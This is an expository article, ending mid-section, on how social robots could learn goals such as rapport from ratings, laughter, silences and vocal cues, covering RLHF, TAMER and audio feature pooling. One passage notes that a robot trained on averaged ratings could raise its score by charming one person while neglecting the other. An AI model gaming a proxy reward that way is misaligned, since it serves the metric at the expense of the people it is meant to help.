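# Learning social goals from explicit and implicit social signals in human-robot interaction

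## Social goals, social signals and learning from reward

Social robots are physical machines that interact and communicate with people. *Reinforcement Learning Approaches in Social Robotics* (Akalin and Loutfi, 2021) describes uses ranging from entertainment to eldercare. Engineers can write such a robot's behaviour by hand or have the robot learn it. A common way of learning from experience is reinforcement learning, in which the machine tries an action, receives a numerical reward, and gradually shifts towards actions that bring higher rewards. For a robot that stacks boxes, an engineer can compute the reward from the state of the boxes. If a robot or chatbot is meant to help two people get on better, the reward has to be derived from their behaviour, most of which they do not intend as an evaluation of the machine. Research on learning social goals studies how to turn that behaviour into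 a reward.

### A robot and two people

In one hypothetical interaction, a small robot sits on a table between Mara and Joel, who have just started work in the same office. The robot's job is to help them build rapport, the quality of a relationship as it emerges in an interaction. The classic components of rapport are mutual attentiveness, positivity and coordination. The robot asks what each of them found strangest about the first week. Joel laughs briefly, Mara raises an eyebrow once, and then nobody speaks for three seconds.

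The hardware for this scene exists. *Robot can reduce superior's dominance in group discussions with human social hierarchy* (2025) used Sota, a child-like robot 28 cm tall, and a module of twelve directional microphones in the middle of the discussion table. A local computer worked out in real time where each voice came from and, with speech recognition, who was speaking. With a camera as well, the robot could record where Mara and Joel look, how far apart they sit and which facial muscles move. The microphones could capture words, laughter, interruptions, the length of each silence, and prosody (the pitch, loudness, rhythm and timing of speech). *Social signal processing* (Vinciarelli, Pantic and Bourlard, 2009) lists gaze, posture, prosody, silence and distance among the cues relevant to rapport.

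All of this is measured in units such as degrees, hertz, seconds and centimetres, and none of it includes a score for how well a question went, such as 7 out of 10. A sensor can measure three seconds of silence, but somebody has to judge whether that silence is a bad sign.

Designers have often avoided the problem by relying on human judgement instead of learning. The Sota at the discussion table acts when conditions the researchers set in advance are met. *Can I Trust You?* (2020) describes an earlier mediator robot that gave two people feedback on a scripted conversation, using a system that analysed interest, dominance and agreement. In the Japanese drugstore studied in *Multimodal Rapport Estimation in Real-World HRI* (2026), a human operator spoke through the robot and steered its gestures and gaze. *What Could a Social Mediator Robot Do?* (2023) collected video clips of everyday situations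 that had a human mediator, or could have used one, to work out what role a robot would have to play.

### Signals, feedback and goals

Joel's laugh and Mara's eyebrow are social signals, which are observable behaviours, verbal or nonverbal, from which others infer attitudes, feelings or intentions. Vinciarelli, in *Introduction*, the opening chapter of a book on the field, quotes three competing definitions and identifies what they have in common. People display the signals observably, the signals change something in other people (an impression, a belief, an answering signal), and the changes follow regularities. These regularities make the engineering possible, since a model could learn nothing from random reactions. Researchers already use social signals to estimate rapport, satisfaction and engagement, as *Classification of User Satisfaction in HRI with Social Signals in the Wild* (2025)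 describes.

Describing a signal is different from interpreting it. In an example from Vinciarelli and colleagues, one coder records a furrowed brow as a movement that lowers the eyebrows and pulls them together, while another records it as "anger". Software can aim to describe the movement without inferring what the person feels, but a reward needs something closer to the interpretation.

Some signals carry feedback for the robot. Explicit feedback is an evaluation a person gives on purpose, such as a button press, a rating or a ranking. Implicit feedback is evaluative information in behaviour that the person did not mean as instruction. If Joel taps a thumbs-up on a tablet, that is explicit feedback. His laugh is implicit feedback if the question caused it, but he may be laughing at something he remembered. *Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* (Metz, Lindner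 and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of someone who grimaces while a household robot cleans badly. The grimace is informative even though the person is not trying to teach the robot.

For Metz and colleagues, the technical difference between explicit and implicit signals is whether software has to interpret them. A program can use a slider position directly, but it needs a statistical model to estimate a value from a grimace. They therefore count a spoken "I was not satisfied" as implicit, because software must interpret the words. By the test of purpose, it is plainly explicit. The two tests give the same result for button presses and eyebrow movements but different results for speech, which matters for any agent that talks.

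A social goal is defined by how people relate or feel, such as rapport, comfort or engagement. Plenty of social behaviour has no such goal. Akalin and Loutfi describe a Pepper robot that learned to greet people, using a touch sensor on its hand to detect handshakes. It received a reward of 1 for a successful handshake and −0.1 for an unsuccessful one. Scoring was easy because the sensor could detect whether the robot had achieved its goal. The robot would receive the same reward even if the person disliked the handshake.

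### Reward, policy and reward model

Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, explains basic terms of reinforcement learning with a thermostat that reads the room temperature and can turn a heater on or off. Its reward, the number that training pushes an agent to increase, is 1 whenever the room is within two degrees of a 70°F target and 0 otherwise. Its policy is the rule it uses to choose its next action. At first the policy is nearly random and the temperature swings wildly. Through trial and error, choices that led to reward become more frequent, until the policy is something like "on below 70, off otherwise".

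An agent normally works towards the sum of its future rewards, with later ones counting for less:

$$G_t = R_{t+1} + \gamma R_{t+2} + \gamma^2 R_{t+3} + \dots$$

Here $R_{t+1}$ is the next reward and $\gamma$, the discount factor, lies between 0 and 1. With $\gamma = 0.9$, a reward ten steps later counts for about a third as much. Including later rewards in the sum matters at Mara and Joel's table because they may joke in ten minutes about a question that falls flat now.

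All of this presupposes that somebody could write down "within two degrees". For many tasks nobody can, although anybody can recognise success. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, worked with simulated robots and Atari games. They showed people pairs of clips, each one to two seconds long, and asked which was better. From the answers they trained a reward model, a model that predicts the reward of an action or utterance. If $R_1$ and $R_2$ are the total rewards it predicts for two clips, the predicted probability that a person prefers clip 1 is

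$$P(1 \succ 2) = \frac{e^{R_1}}{e^{R_1} + e^{R_2}}$$

If two options have equal total predicted rewards, each has a 50% chance of being chosen; if the totals are 2 and 1, the option with the higher total has a 73% chance. Training adjusts the predicted rewards until these probabilities fit the choices people made. At the same time, the policy trains on the predicted reward as it would on a reward function written by an engineer. People judged less than 1% of the agent's interactions because the reward model evaluated the rest, and about an hour of their time was enough to teach a simulated robot a backflip.

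This approach is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), and it became famous through ChatGPT. In Lambert's outline, developers start with a language model that can follow a user's questions, collect people's preferences between its answers, fit a reward model to those preferences, and adjust the language model so that its answers score higher. RLHF is now one part of a longer training process. Lambert says plainly that the reward is at best a proxy, a measurable quantity used in place of the goal itself.

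This method would need changes to work with Mara and Joel. Standard RLHF scores one answer to one prompt, then takes another prompt from a dataset, so the answer doesn't affect what comes next. The robot's question does affect what Mara says next. Also, the people who compared clips for Christiano and colleagues were contractors with instructions and a stream of clips to get through, while Mara and Joel came to talk to each other.

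### No formula for the error

Mathur, Liang and Morency (2024), in *Advancing Social Intelligence in AI Agents*, discuss a scene much like this one, in which a robot observes two people and has the social goal of facilitating rapport between them. The paper is a position paper based on a literature review (the search found 3,257 papers) and reports no experiment. It argues that such agents must learn from implicit signals as well as explicit ones, because nobody can expect people to give regular ratings. People may not even know the agent's goal, which would make it hard for them to rate its progress.

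They contrast this with object detection, such as finding a cup in a photograph. The program draws a rectangle around the cup, and the error is the mismatch between that rectangle and one drawn by a person. Training reduces this error. People supply the labels here too, and their rectangles differ slightly, but the differences are scattered around the cup's actual edges.

Mathur and colleagues borrow a distinction from the philosopher John Searle. A person has physical properties whatever anyone thinks, while "friend" and "stranger" exist only because people perceive and treat each other as such. Rapport is of the second kind, so two people can disagree about the rapport between them without either being wrong.

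The disagreement shows up in data. *Detecting Low Rapport During Natural Interactions in Small Groups from Non-Verbal Behaviour* (2018) covers 22 conversations among three or four people. In half of them at least one participant fell in the lowest quarter of rapport scores, and in every one of those eleven, somebody else at the table did not. Hayashi, Kimura and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating Role of Big Five Personality Traits in Audio-Visual Rapport Estimation*, had 48 pairs of friends talk online and asked each partner separately for a rating. They split person $i$'s rating of person $j$ into parts:

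$$X_{ij} = M + p_i + t_j + g_{ij}$$

$M$ is the group average, $p_i$ is how generously $i$ rates everyone, $t_j$ is how well everyone rates $j$, and $g_{ij}$ is whatever is specific to $i$'s view of $j$. In an invented example, Mara and Joel honestly rate each other after the same conversation, and the group average is 100. Mara is a generous rater (+10), people are slow to warm to Joel (−5), and she has a little extra liking for him (+3), so she reports 108. Joel is a stingy rater (−8), people like Mara (+4), and he is slightly reserved about her in particular (−2), so he reports 94.

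Asking outside observers does not settle how much rapport an interaction has. In *Reading the Social Clock*, six observers rated rapport in 130 interactions. The correlation between one observer's ratings and the average of the other five was 0.40, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none. The observers were picking up on something in common, but each rating also depended a good deal on who gave it.

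Mathur and colleagues conclude that a single number on a fixed scale cannot represent constructs of this kind. This is a problem for reinforcement learning, which uses a single number as its reward. One can object that RLHF has had the same problem for years. People also disagree about which of two answers is better, and Metz and colleagues note that a true reward function might not exist where quality is a matter of taste. Developers still fit a reward model to the mixed opinions and get a usable compromise.

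The objection is right that subjectivity alone does not prevent learning. But the compromise causes more problems at the table, where Mara's rating of 108 and Joel's 94 average 101. A robot trained on the average can improve its score by charming Mara further while Joel's rating stays the same, whereas one trained on the lower rating would attend to Joel. The designer cannot determine which reward is right from a recording of the conversation.

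### Fleeting, sparse and dependent on context

Mathur and colleagues describe implicit signals as fleeting, sparse and dependent on context, and each property adds a different technical problem.

A brief signal is hard to detect. The paper's example is a vocal cue that lasts one second, and Vinciarelli and colleagues put the shortest social signals in the range of milliseconds. Software that summarises the audio in ten-second blocks would blend Joel's laugh with nine seconds of other sound. It also has to separate the laugh from Mara's voice and attribute it to Joel. If it misses the laugh, Joel will not repeat it for the robot.

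A sparse signal provides little data, as when an actor raises an eyebrow once to indicate disapproval. Suppose Mara does this once in a twenty-minute conversation. Collecting 700 such signals, the number of human comparisons that Christiano and colleagues used on their simulated robotics tasks, would take more than 230 hours of conversation. Their contractors typically took three to five seconds per comparison, so 700 comparisons would take about an hour. The drugstore robot produced 131 sessions in 32 hours of operation over six days.

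The long stretches without a signal also carry information. Mathur and colleagues point out that much social meaning lies in what is absent, such as an omitted glance or an unsaid word, while most models learn from what is present. To detect a missing smile, a model needs to know roughly how often that person smiles, which varies enormously between people. In the small-group conversations, some participants hardly smiled and others smiled almost constantly.

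Because the meaning of a social signal depends on context, interpreting it would remain a problem even with perfect sensors. In *Social Signal Bench* (2026), a taxonomy of twelve signals as an observer perceives them, the uncertainty and hesitation group shares six observable cues with the scepticism and disagreement group. Even when a detector correctly identifies one of these cues, it can be unclear whether Mara doubts the question or is just thinking about it.

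The three-second silence is a harder case because its meaning can reverse. *Long gaps between turns are awkward for strangers but not for friends* reports that long gaps lower the feeling of connection between strangers and raise it between friends. If a reward model receives only the length of each silence and trains on a mixture of friends and strangers, the two effects could roughly cancel out. More recordings of the same kind would then only give a more precise estimate of an average effect near zero.

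Ratings of rapport can also vary with the observer's culture. In *Beyond Stereotypes*, Arab observers gave somewhat higher ratings than German observers, averaging 5.29 against 4.99, and the researchers could not say whether the Arab observers were more generous or were responding to different cues. For Mara and Joel, the model would need facts that a microphone can't record, such as how long they have known each other and whether a question about someone's first week is considered friendly or nosy in that office.

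## Why explicit feedback is not enough

Laughs and silences are hard to interpret, so one alternative is to give Mara and Joel an approval button and a disapproval button. Agents can learn quickly from these buttons, at least when the person pressing them has nothing else to do.

### Learning from button presses

*Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement* (Knox and Stone, 2009) introduced TAMER (Training an Agent Manually via Evaluative Reinforcement). In one experiment, a person watched a program play Tetris and pressed one key to approve of the last placement of a piece or another to disapprove. Pressing a key several times made the signal stronger.

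From these presses the agent learns a model, $\hat{H}(s,a)$, which predicts the feedback $h$ that the trainer would give for action $a$ in situation $s$. After each press, the agent compares the prediction with what the trainer did and adjusts the model's weights $w$:

$$w \leftarrow w + \alpha\,\big(h - \hat{H}(s,a)\big)\,f(s,a)$$

$f(s,a)$ is a list of numbers describing the move, such as its effect on the height of the stack, and $\alpha$ is a small step size. If the model predicted 0.2 and the trainer pressed the approval key once, for +1, the error is 0.8, so the update raises the prediction for this placement and similar ones. When the next piece appears, the agent computes a prediction for every possible placement and picks the placement with the highest prediction.

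TAMER leaves out the sum of future rewards that reinforcement learning normally uses. A trainer who disapproves of where a Tetris piece was placed has usually already considered the trouble it will cause later, so the agent treats the trainer's button press as a full judgment of the move. This makes credit assignment (working out which earlier actions caused a later outcome) much easier. In Tetris, the agent applies each press to the previous piece. In a second task, a simulated car had to rock its way out of a valley. It acted about every 150 milliseconds, too fast for anyone to judge single actions, so the agent spread each press over the actions taken 0.2 to 0.6 seconds earlier to allow for human reaction time.

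Nine people trained Tetris agents, which cleared an average of about 66 lines per game by the third game. The best algorithms that learned without a trainer eventually cleared hundreds of thousands of lines, but they learned nothing in their first 500 games. At least a quarter of the trainers did not know how to program.

Deliberate evaluation can work very well, but these trainers had sat down to judge Tetris moves. They also knew what good play looked like and could see the result of a move almost at once. Mara and Joel, by contrast, are busy talking to each other.

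### Trainers stop, and more feedback does not always help

Even under good conditions, people give less explicit feedback as training goes on. Most of Knox and Stone's Tetris trainers had stopped giving feedback by the end of the fifth game. *Facial Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Dibeklioğlu and colleagues, 2021) reports that trainers in TAMER studies generally give copious feedback early in training and very little afterwards. Partly for this reason, the study tested whether the facial expressions of 498 museum visitors could replace key presses.

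*Using Informative Behavior to Increase Engagement in the TAMER Framework*, by Li, Hung and colleagues, has the longest record, from 51 people who could train a Tetris agent over the internet for up to seven days. Everyone using the standard interface had stopped by the fifteenth block of 200 moves.

Akalin and Loutfi attribute the decline to boredom and fatigue. Knox and Stone's trainers instead said they did not think they could make the agent play any better. A decline for that reason is harmless in Tetris, because the game stays the same and the agent can keep its policy. It would matter more for a robot in an office, since a question that suits two people in their first week may not suit them three months later.

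Designers can get people to give more feedback, but the extra feedback may not help much. Li, Hung and colleagues showed some trainers a bar graph of the agent's uncertainty about its moves, and these trainers gave 390% more feedback than those with the standard interface. Their agents cleared an average of 645 lines per game, compared with 927 for agents trained with the standard interface. Trainers who saw a graph of the agent's scores gave 165% more feedback, and their agents cleared 1,242 lines. With so few trainers, neither difference in lines cleared from the standard interface was statistically significant. Still, the extra feedback from trainers who saw the uncertainty graph clearly didn't lead to better play, perhaps because they were trying to bring the bars down.

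In *How humans teach agents*, Knox, Glass and colleagues tested whether an agent could get more feedback by choosing moves it had rated as worse whenever the trainer's feedback dropped off. Across all trainers, this made no significant difference to the amount of feedback. Feedback seemed to increase among those who trained their agents well, but the evidence was marginal. Over the full group, agents that always chose their best-rated move learned to play better.

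### Guidance that looks like praise

The meaning of a button press is also less clear than TAMER assumes. In *Reinforcement Learning with Human Teachers*, Thomaz, Hoffman and Breazeal used a video game called Sophie's Kitchen, in which a virtual robot learns to bake a cake using ingredients and utensils. Eighteen people trained Sophie by dragging the mouse to send rewards between −1 and 1. They could click on an object to send a reward about that object. The instructions described these messages as feedback and explained that participants could not tell Sophie what to do.

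Many participants tried to tell Sophie what to do next anyway. The clearest sign was a positive reward given to an empty bowl or tray on the shelf while Sophie stood facing it. Since there was no achievement to reward, Thomaz and colleagues interpreted this as a suggestion to pick the object up. Fifteen of the 18 participants gave rewards of this kind. For eight people, fewer than half of the object rewards concerned the object Sophie had used last. Some participants said in interviews that they had not understood what the object rewards meant to Sophie, so a few of these clicks may have come from confusion. Others said they had been pointing to the object she should use next.

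The learning algorithm had no way to represent a suggestion. If Sophie had just turned towards the shelf, the algorithm treated a reward meant as "now take the bowl" as a reward for turning. Knox and Stone told trainers of the simulated car not to reward an action they expected but had not yet seen. A researcher can give volunteers this instruction, but it is harder to imagine a robot giving it to new colleagues.

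People also gave mostly positive rewards, 69.8% on average, and most participants already leaned towards praise in the first quarter of training, well before Sophie behaved correctly. They may have wanted to encourage her, or given up on negative rewards because she did not visibly react to them. Either way, an agent that treats every positive reward as evidence of a good action will overrate its early mistakes.

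Sophie's Kitchen is also the best evidence that feedback does not always decline over time. Thomaz and colleagues expected it to decline, but the number of rewards per action rose over the first three quarters of training. Participants said they gave more once they realised it was helping. They were also paid between $5 and $10, depending on how well Sophie baked. This suggests that people can keep giving feedback when they see progress and have a stake in it, at least for the length of one game.

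### What a trainer's silence can mean

TAMER does not update its model when the trainer presses no button. Knox and Stone chose this because the trainer may not be paying attention, or may have stopped giving feedback once the agent was good enough. This is cautious, but it discards information, because people differ in when they bother to respond.

An agent can use silence if it has a model of the trainer's strategy. Let $q$ be the probability, before the trainer has had a chance to respond, that an action was right. Let $m_r$ and $m_w$ be the probabilities that this trainer stays silent after a right action and after a wrong one. By Bayes' rule,

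$$P(\text{right} \mid \text{silence}) = \frac{q\,m_r}{q\,m_r + (1-q)\,m_w}$$

A hypothetical trainer who mostly praises might stay silent after 30% of right actions and 80% of wrong ones. If right and wrong were equally likely beforehand, this trainer's silence lowers the probability that the action was right from 50% to 27%. If the trainer mostly corrects instead, and the two percentages are swapped, silence raises the probability to 73%. The agent can estimate a person's habits from actions it has already judged using clear feedback, then use those habits to interpret the unclear cases.

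The participants in Sophie's Kitchen tended towards the first type. Knox and Stone's instructions encouraged the second, at least late in training, by telling some trainers they could stop giving feedback once the agent never lost. An agent that assumed the wrong type would learn the opposite of what the trainer meant.

All of this works only if the person is watching and could have responded. Mara and Joel will leave nearly everything the robot does unrated, whether it is good or bad. With $m_r$ and $m_w$ both at 99%, the formula leaves the initial 50% unchanged.

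### Asking for ratings during a conversation

If the robot asked for a rating each time it spoke, and it spoke once a minute, it would make twenty requests in twenty minutes. Each would take only a few seconds to answer. The larger problem is that Joel would have to rate a question while Mara was answering it, possibly where she could see his rating. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (Liu, Zhang and Choi, 2025) also gives disruption as a reason not to ask users for direct feedback. The paper does not measure the disruption, so this evidence is weaker than the evidence that trainers stop giving feedback.

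Mara and Joel may also rate something other than the robot's goal, because they may not know what that goal is, as Mathur and colleagues warn. Knox and Stone, by contrast, define their problem so that the trainer understands the measure of success in advance. It seems to matter less whether people know that the machine is learning. Knox, Glass and colleagues told one group that they were teaching a Tetris agent and another that they were critiquing a recording, and found that the two groups gave feedback about as often and produced agents of similar quality. But good Tetris is easy to recognise in either role. Mara might honestly press approve because a question made her laugh, even though it embarrassed Joel, and her rating would push the robot away from its goal.

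The robot could announce that it is trying to build rapport. That might improve the ratings, or it might make two people who have just met self-conscious about whether they are getting on.

### What chatbot users give

Data from chatbots and other AI tools suggest that people give little explicit feedback when nobody has recruited them as trainers. In 40,000 sessions with a Chinese AI assistant, *UXBench* (Hong, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) counted 65 presses of the dislike button, equivalent to 0.16% of sessions, and 10,337 cases in which a user repeated a request, another sign of dissatisfaction. Ratings were somewhat more common for an AI tool that reviews research papers, whose users voted 1.5% of its comments up and 1.0% down (*Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems*, 2026). *Reading Between the Lines* (2025) found that developers using the coding assistant Cider Chat gave thumbs-up and thumbs-down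 ratings far less often than they expressed sentiment that software could detect in their messages.

Corrective replies are much more common. Jin, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction*, used a language model to classify user messages in WildChat, a collection of over a million conversations with ChatGPT. In 26.5% of messages, the user tried again and added feedback, such as a request for more detail. Only 1.25% expressed praise or satisfaction. After the fifth turn, retries with feedback made up 83% of messages. Liu and colleagues labelled a much smaller sample by hand and also found that corrections were frequent in later turns and praise was rare. Satisfied users have less reason to continue a conversation, so longer ones probably overrepresent dissatisfied users.

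Most of these replies are implicit feedback, because someone who writes "could you label the y-axis?" wants a better chart and is not trying to grade the assistant. They can still help train a model. Jin and colleagues had a model rewrite its unsatisfactory answers in line with the user's reply, then trained it to prefer the rewrite to the original. With simulated users who pointed out errors in mathematics, average accuracy on four reasoning benchmarks rose from 26.5% to 31.8%. With real users' messages, they found that filtering out low-quality data was essential.

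Liu and colleagues got mixed results from training on users' complaints. They had a stronger model write new answers to requests that had drawn complaints, either with the complaint in view or from scratch, and trained two small models on the answers. With WildChat data, including the complaint improved the small models' performance on a set of 80 short questions but worsened it on longer, more complex requests. On those, one small model scored 31.8 after training on answers that took account of complaints, and 56.2 after training on fresh answers to randomly chosen requests. One explanation they suggest is that the harder requests were already clear, and that training a model to guess at unspoken wishes made it follow instructions less closely. Praise was rare, and it also needs checking before use because some users praised the model for complying with harmful requests.

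A social robot may not get many corrections. Chatbot users rephrase their requests because they need the answer, but Mara and Joel do not need the robot to ask them anything. If they dislike a question, they can change the subject instead of correcting it.

### The case for explicit ratings

Ratings can be useful even when they are rare. A dislike almost certainly means that the response displeased the user, whereas Hong and colleagues note that a user may share a response because they are pleased with it or because they want to complain about it. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) argues for using the heart emoji that users can attach to a chatbot's reply. Hearts are rare, but they are easy to interpret and correlate with measures of long-term satisfaction, such as whether users return, and a large service can collect enough of them.

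The argument that explicit feedback is not enough is stronger for small services. At the rate Hong and colleagues found, an assistant with a million sessions a day would collect about 1,600 dislikes a day, while the drugstore robot, with 131 sessions in total, would most likely collect none. A company can also pool ratings from strangers to learn what makes a good answer in general, but a robot at a table with two people has to detect how those two are getting on.

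A session rating, one score that a person gives to a whole interaction after it ends, avoids most of these problems. Mara and Joel could each tap a number from 1 to 7 on the way out. This would take a few seconds and wouldn't interrupt the interaction, and the robot could explain at that point what it had been trying to do. Researchers have trained conversational agents on such scores.

Mathur and colleagues are therefore right that a social robot cannot reasonably expect regular feedback on each of its actions, which is a narrower claim than that people will not give feedback. The robot can expect an occasional comment and perhaps a score at the end. But if it asked Joel and Mara twenty questions and both tapped 5, it could not tell from the scores which question made Joel laugh and which made Mara raise an eyebrow.

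## Fleeting vocal cues

Joel's laugh comes right after a particular question, which gives it an advantage over a rating tapped on the way out. To use the laugh, the robot's software has to detect it and estimate how much it has to do with the question.

### What a voice can indicate

People's voices usually get higher and louder when they are excited, but also when they are angry. A rise in Joel's pitch is therefore better evidence of how strongly he feels than of whether he is pleased. His recorded loudness also depends on his distance from the microphone. In an open space, doubling that distance, as Joel does if he leans back from 40 centimetres to 80, lowers the recorded level by about 6 decibels.

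Laughter comes closer to an evaluation. *Multimodal Rapport Estimation in Real-World HRI* describes high-rapport customers in the drugstore who asked questions and kept the exchange going with laughter, and low-rapport customers who ignored the robot or walked away mid-utterance. But people also laugh from embarrassment or to soften a disagreement. The cause of a laugh is clearest when the robot has just tried to be funny, and researchers have trained a joke-telling robot on laughter and smiles. A sigh is more ambiguous, since people sigh from boredom, relief or tiredness.

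Hesitation, such as an "um" or a restarted sentence, suggests that someone is finding it hard to put an answer together, either because they are reluctant or because the question needs thought. A delayed reply is ambiguous in the same way, and its meaning also depends on whether the speakers are friends or strangers. The robot may also cause the delay, if Mara is waiting to find out whether it has finished speaking.

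Software can easily confuse interruptions with backchannels (short listener sounds such as "mm-hm") because both occur near or during another person's turn. A backchannel usually shows that the listener is following, but not necessarily agreeing. An interruption can be an attempt to take over or a sign of enthusiasm. *Spoken DialogSum* (2025) takes typical timings from CANDOR, a large collection of recorded video conversations. Interruptions begin about 0.45 seconds before the other speaker finishes, and backchannels begin about 0.2 seconds after. A system that measured timing only to the nearest second could not use it to tell them apart.

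Even precise timing doesn't establish whether someone intends to interrupt. *Semantic-Aware Interruption Detection in Spoken Dialogue Systems* (2026) notes that confirming this intention often takes a little more speech after the first trigger word. The detector therefore trains on clips that include some of this extra speech before it has to answer "interrupt". This causes a short delay, during which the robot keeps talking over someone who does want to interrupt.

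### From waveform to features

A digital audio recording is a list of air-pressure measurements, commonly 16,000 per second for speech. Software cuts the list into overlapping frames, which might each last 25 milliseconds and start 10 milliseconds apart. At that spacing, a one-second laugh covers about 100 frames. The software computes a few features from each frame or short run of frames.

The fundamental frequency, which listeners perceive as pitch, is the rate at which the vocal folds open and close. If the waveform repeats every 5 milliseconds, the frequency is 200 hertz (Hz). Energy, which corresponds roughly to loudness, is the sum of the squared measurements in the frame, usually on a logarithmic scale. Jitter measures how unsteady the voice is from one cycle to the next. If $T_1, \dots, T_N$ are the lengths of successive cycles,

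$$\text{jitter} = \frac{\frac{1}{N-1}\sum_{i=1}^{N-1} |T_{i+1} - T_i|}{\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} T_i}$$

For cycles of 5.0, 5.1, 4.9 and 5.0 milliseconds, the average change is 0.13 milliseconds and the average length is 5.0, so jitter is about 2.7%.

These features are easy to interpret but fragile. A waveform that repeats every 5 milliseconds also repeats every 10, so in a noisy room a pitch tracker may report 100 Hz instead of 200. A sigh that is only breath has no fundamental frequency, so a system that relies on pitch and jitter will miss it.

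The main alternative is a learned embedding, a long list of numbers that a neural network produces from the sound. HuBERT, the audio model in the drugstore study, learned by predicting hidden stretches of unlabelled speech from the sound around them. To do this, it had to represent many properties of speech, including some for which nobody had written a formula. The study used a version that represents each utterance as 1,024 numbers. No single number corresponds to "pitch" or "laughter", so an engineer cannot easily check which property of the voice a prediction depends on.

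A second model then uses the features or embeddings from a stretch of time to predict something, such as an emotion label or an enjoyment score. *JoyAI-Talker* (2026), a voice agent for empathetic conversation, classifies emotion from raw audio with 79.57% accuracy. That is accurate enough to be useful, but the label "happy" describes Joel's voice, not his opinion of the robot's question. The label also may not match what Joel feels. Koch, Harari and colleagues point out that most evidence linking speech to emotion comes from laboratories and concerns emotions that people expressed, acted out or had labelled by others. Their research compares short smartphone recordings from daily life with what the speakers reported feeling at the time.

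### How averaging hides a laugh

Predictions usually cover a window longer than the cue, so the software has to combine many moments into one value, a step called pooling. Suppose Joel talks for ten seconds and laughs during one of them, and a detector gives each second a laughter score $x_t$ between 0 and 1. It scores the second with the laugh 0.9 and each of the other nine 0.1.

Mean pooling takes the average, which is $(0.9 + 9 \times 0.1)/10 = 0.18$, compared with 0.10 without the laugh. If Joel's laugh-free utterances range from 0.05 to 0.20, 0.18 doesn't stand out. Over a twenty-minute conversation, the same laugh would raise the average by less than 0.001. Averaging is nevertheless common. *Aligning Dialogue Agents with Global Feedback* (2025), which divides a conversation's rating among its turns, averages the listener's pitch, intensity, jitter and log energy over each utterance.

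Max pooling keeps only the highest value, 0.9. This preserves the laugh's full value but not its length, so Joel would get the same score for laughing through all ten seconds.

Attention pooling computes a weighted average and learns the weights from data. In its simplest form, a learned number $w$ turns each value into a weight $\alpha_t$, and the pooled value $v$ is the weighted sum:

$$\alpha_t = \frac{e^{w x_t}}{\sum_k e^{w x_k}}, \qquad v = \sum_t \alpha_t x_t$$

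With $w = 5$, the laugh gets 86% of the weight and the pooled value is 0.79. With $w = 0$, every second gets equal weight, so the pooled value is the mean. As $w$ grows, the pooled value approaches the maximum.

Noise changes the comparison. Suppose Joel doesn't laugh, but someone drags a chair for one second and the detector gives the sound a laughter score of 0.8.

| Pooling method | No laugh | One-second laugh | One-second chair noise |
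|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.10 | 0.18 | 0.17 |
| Max | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.80 |
| Attention ($w = 5$) | 0.10 | 0.79 | 0.65 |

Mean pooling gives the chair noise almost no weight, for the same reason it gives the laugh almost none. The other two methods preserve the detector's mistake as well as its correct detections. In practice, attention pooling works on embeddings with hundreds of numbers, so with enough examples of both sounds, it can learn to give chair noises a low weight if their embeddings differ from those of laughs.

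### Whose normal voice?

A raw pitch value means little without knowing whose voice it is. Suppose that Mara's pitch averages 210 Hz with a standard deviation of 30, and Joel's averages 120 Hz with a standard deviation of 15. An utterance at 150 Hz is two standard deviations below normal for Mara and two above normal for Joel. Software can correct for this by subtracting each person's average and dividing by that person's standard deviation:

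$$z = \frac{x - \mu_i}{\sigma_i}$$

Here $\mu_i$ and $\sigma_i$ are the average and standard deviation for person $i$. The robot has to estimate both from speech it has already recorded, and in public places there may be very little. The researchers analysed speech from 97 drugstore customers, who averaged about seven utterances each in sessions averaging less than a minute. The baseline can also include the cues the robot needs to detect. If Joel is nervous throughout his first conversation with Mara, the robot will take his nervous voice for his normal one, and correcting for it will hide the nervousness.

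### Speech-to-Joy

In *Speech-to-Joy* (2025), Santana and colleagues built a model to predict how much people said they had enjoyed a conversation with a robot. The model combines embeddings from pretrained audio and text models using attention pooling, then passes the result to a small network that outputs a score. *Multimodal Rapport Estimation in Real-World HRI* reused this design to estimate rapport in the drugstore and found that audio tended to complement the transcript.

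In the drugstore version, attention works across utterances. If a customer speaks seven times, simple averaging gives each utterance 14% of the weight, while attention can give most of it to the one with a delighted laugh. This reduces the dilution problem but does not remove it, because HuBERT produces many embeddings per second and the software condenses them into one per utterance before the attention step. A short laugh inside a long utterance may already be diluted by then. The researchers also cut the audio at boundaries taken from the transcript, so a laugh with no words around it would fall outside every segment if the speech recogniser left it out.

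Self-reported enjoyment is an attractive target because the score comes from the person who had the experience. But the attention weights do not reliably show which moments that person enjoyed. An utterance can receive a high weight because it helps predict the score, even if what the robot did just before it had no effect on the person's enjoyment.

Irfan, Miniota and colleagues (2024) argue in *Human-Robot Interaction Conversational User Enjoyment Scale (HRI CUES)* that questionnaires alone miss how an interaction develops. They designed a scale for outside observers to rate a person's enjoyment during a conversation. They tried it on 174 minutes of conversation between 25 older adults and a companion robot and found moderate to good agreement. Observers' ratings could give a model more labels per conversation, but they would replace the person's own view with somebody else's.

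### Training voice models on timing

A robot could also learn timing directly from conversations in which it gets the timing wrong. Little such work existed in late 2024, when *WavChat* (2024), a survey of spoken dialogue models, called research on training them with human preferences "virtually absent".

Wu, Mazaré and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning Spoken Dialogue Models from User Interactions*, built a large dataset from conversations between members of the public and Moshi, an open-source voice model. Moshi is full-duplex, so it continuously takes in sound and outputs speech or silence, and both sides can talk at once. Users could discuss whatever they liked. Software transcribed their speech and timestamped every word, and the researchers then discarded the users' audio to protect their privacy.

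A language model used the transcripts to score Moshi's replies on helpfulness, safety, accuracy, following instructions and tone, and on whether Moshi interrupted the user or failed to respond. Because language models do not always judge timestamps reliably, ordinary code also checked for timing errors. For each bad reply, the researchers made a better one. If Moshi had cut the user off, the new reply started after the user had finished. If Moshi had stayed silent, the language model wrote an answer. A speech synthesiser then voiced the users' words at their original times.

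This produced 154,301 pairs of a worse and a better reply, each with its conversational context. The worse reply had only a timing problem in about 57% of pairs, only a content problem in 20%, and both in 23%. When timing was the only problem, Moshi had failed to answer in time in 82% of cases and cut the user off in 18%.

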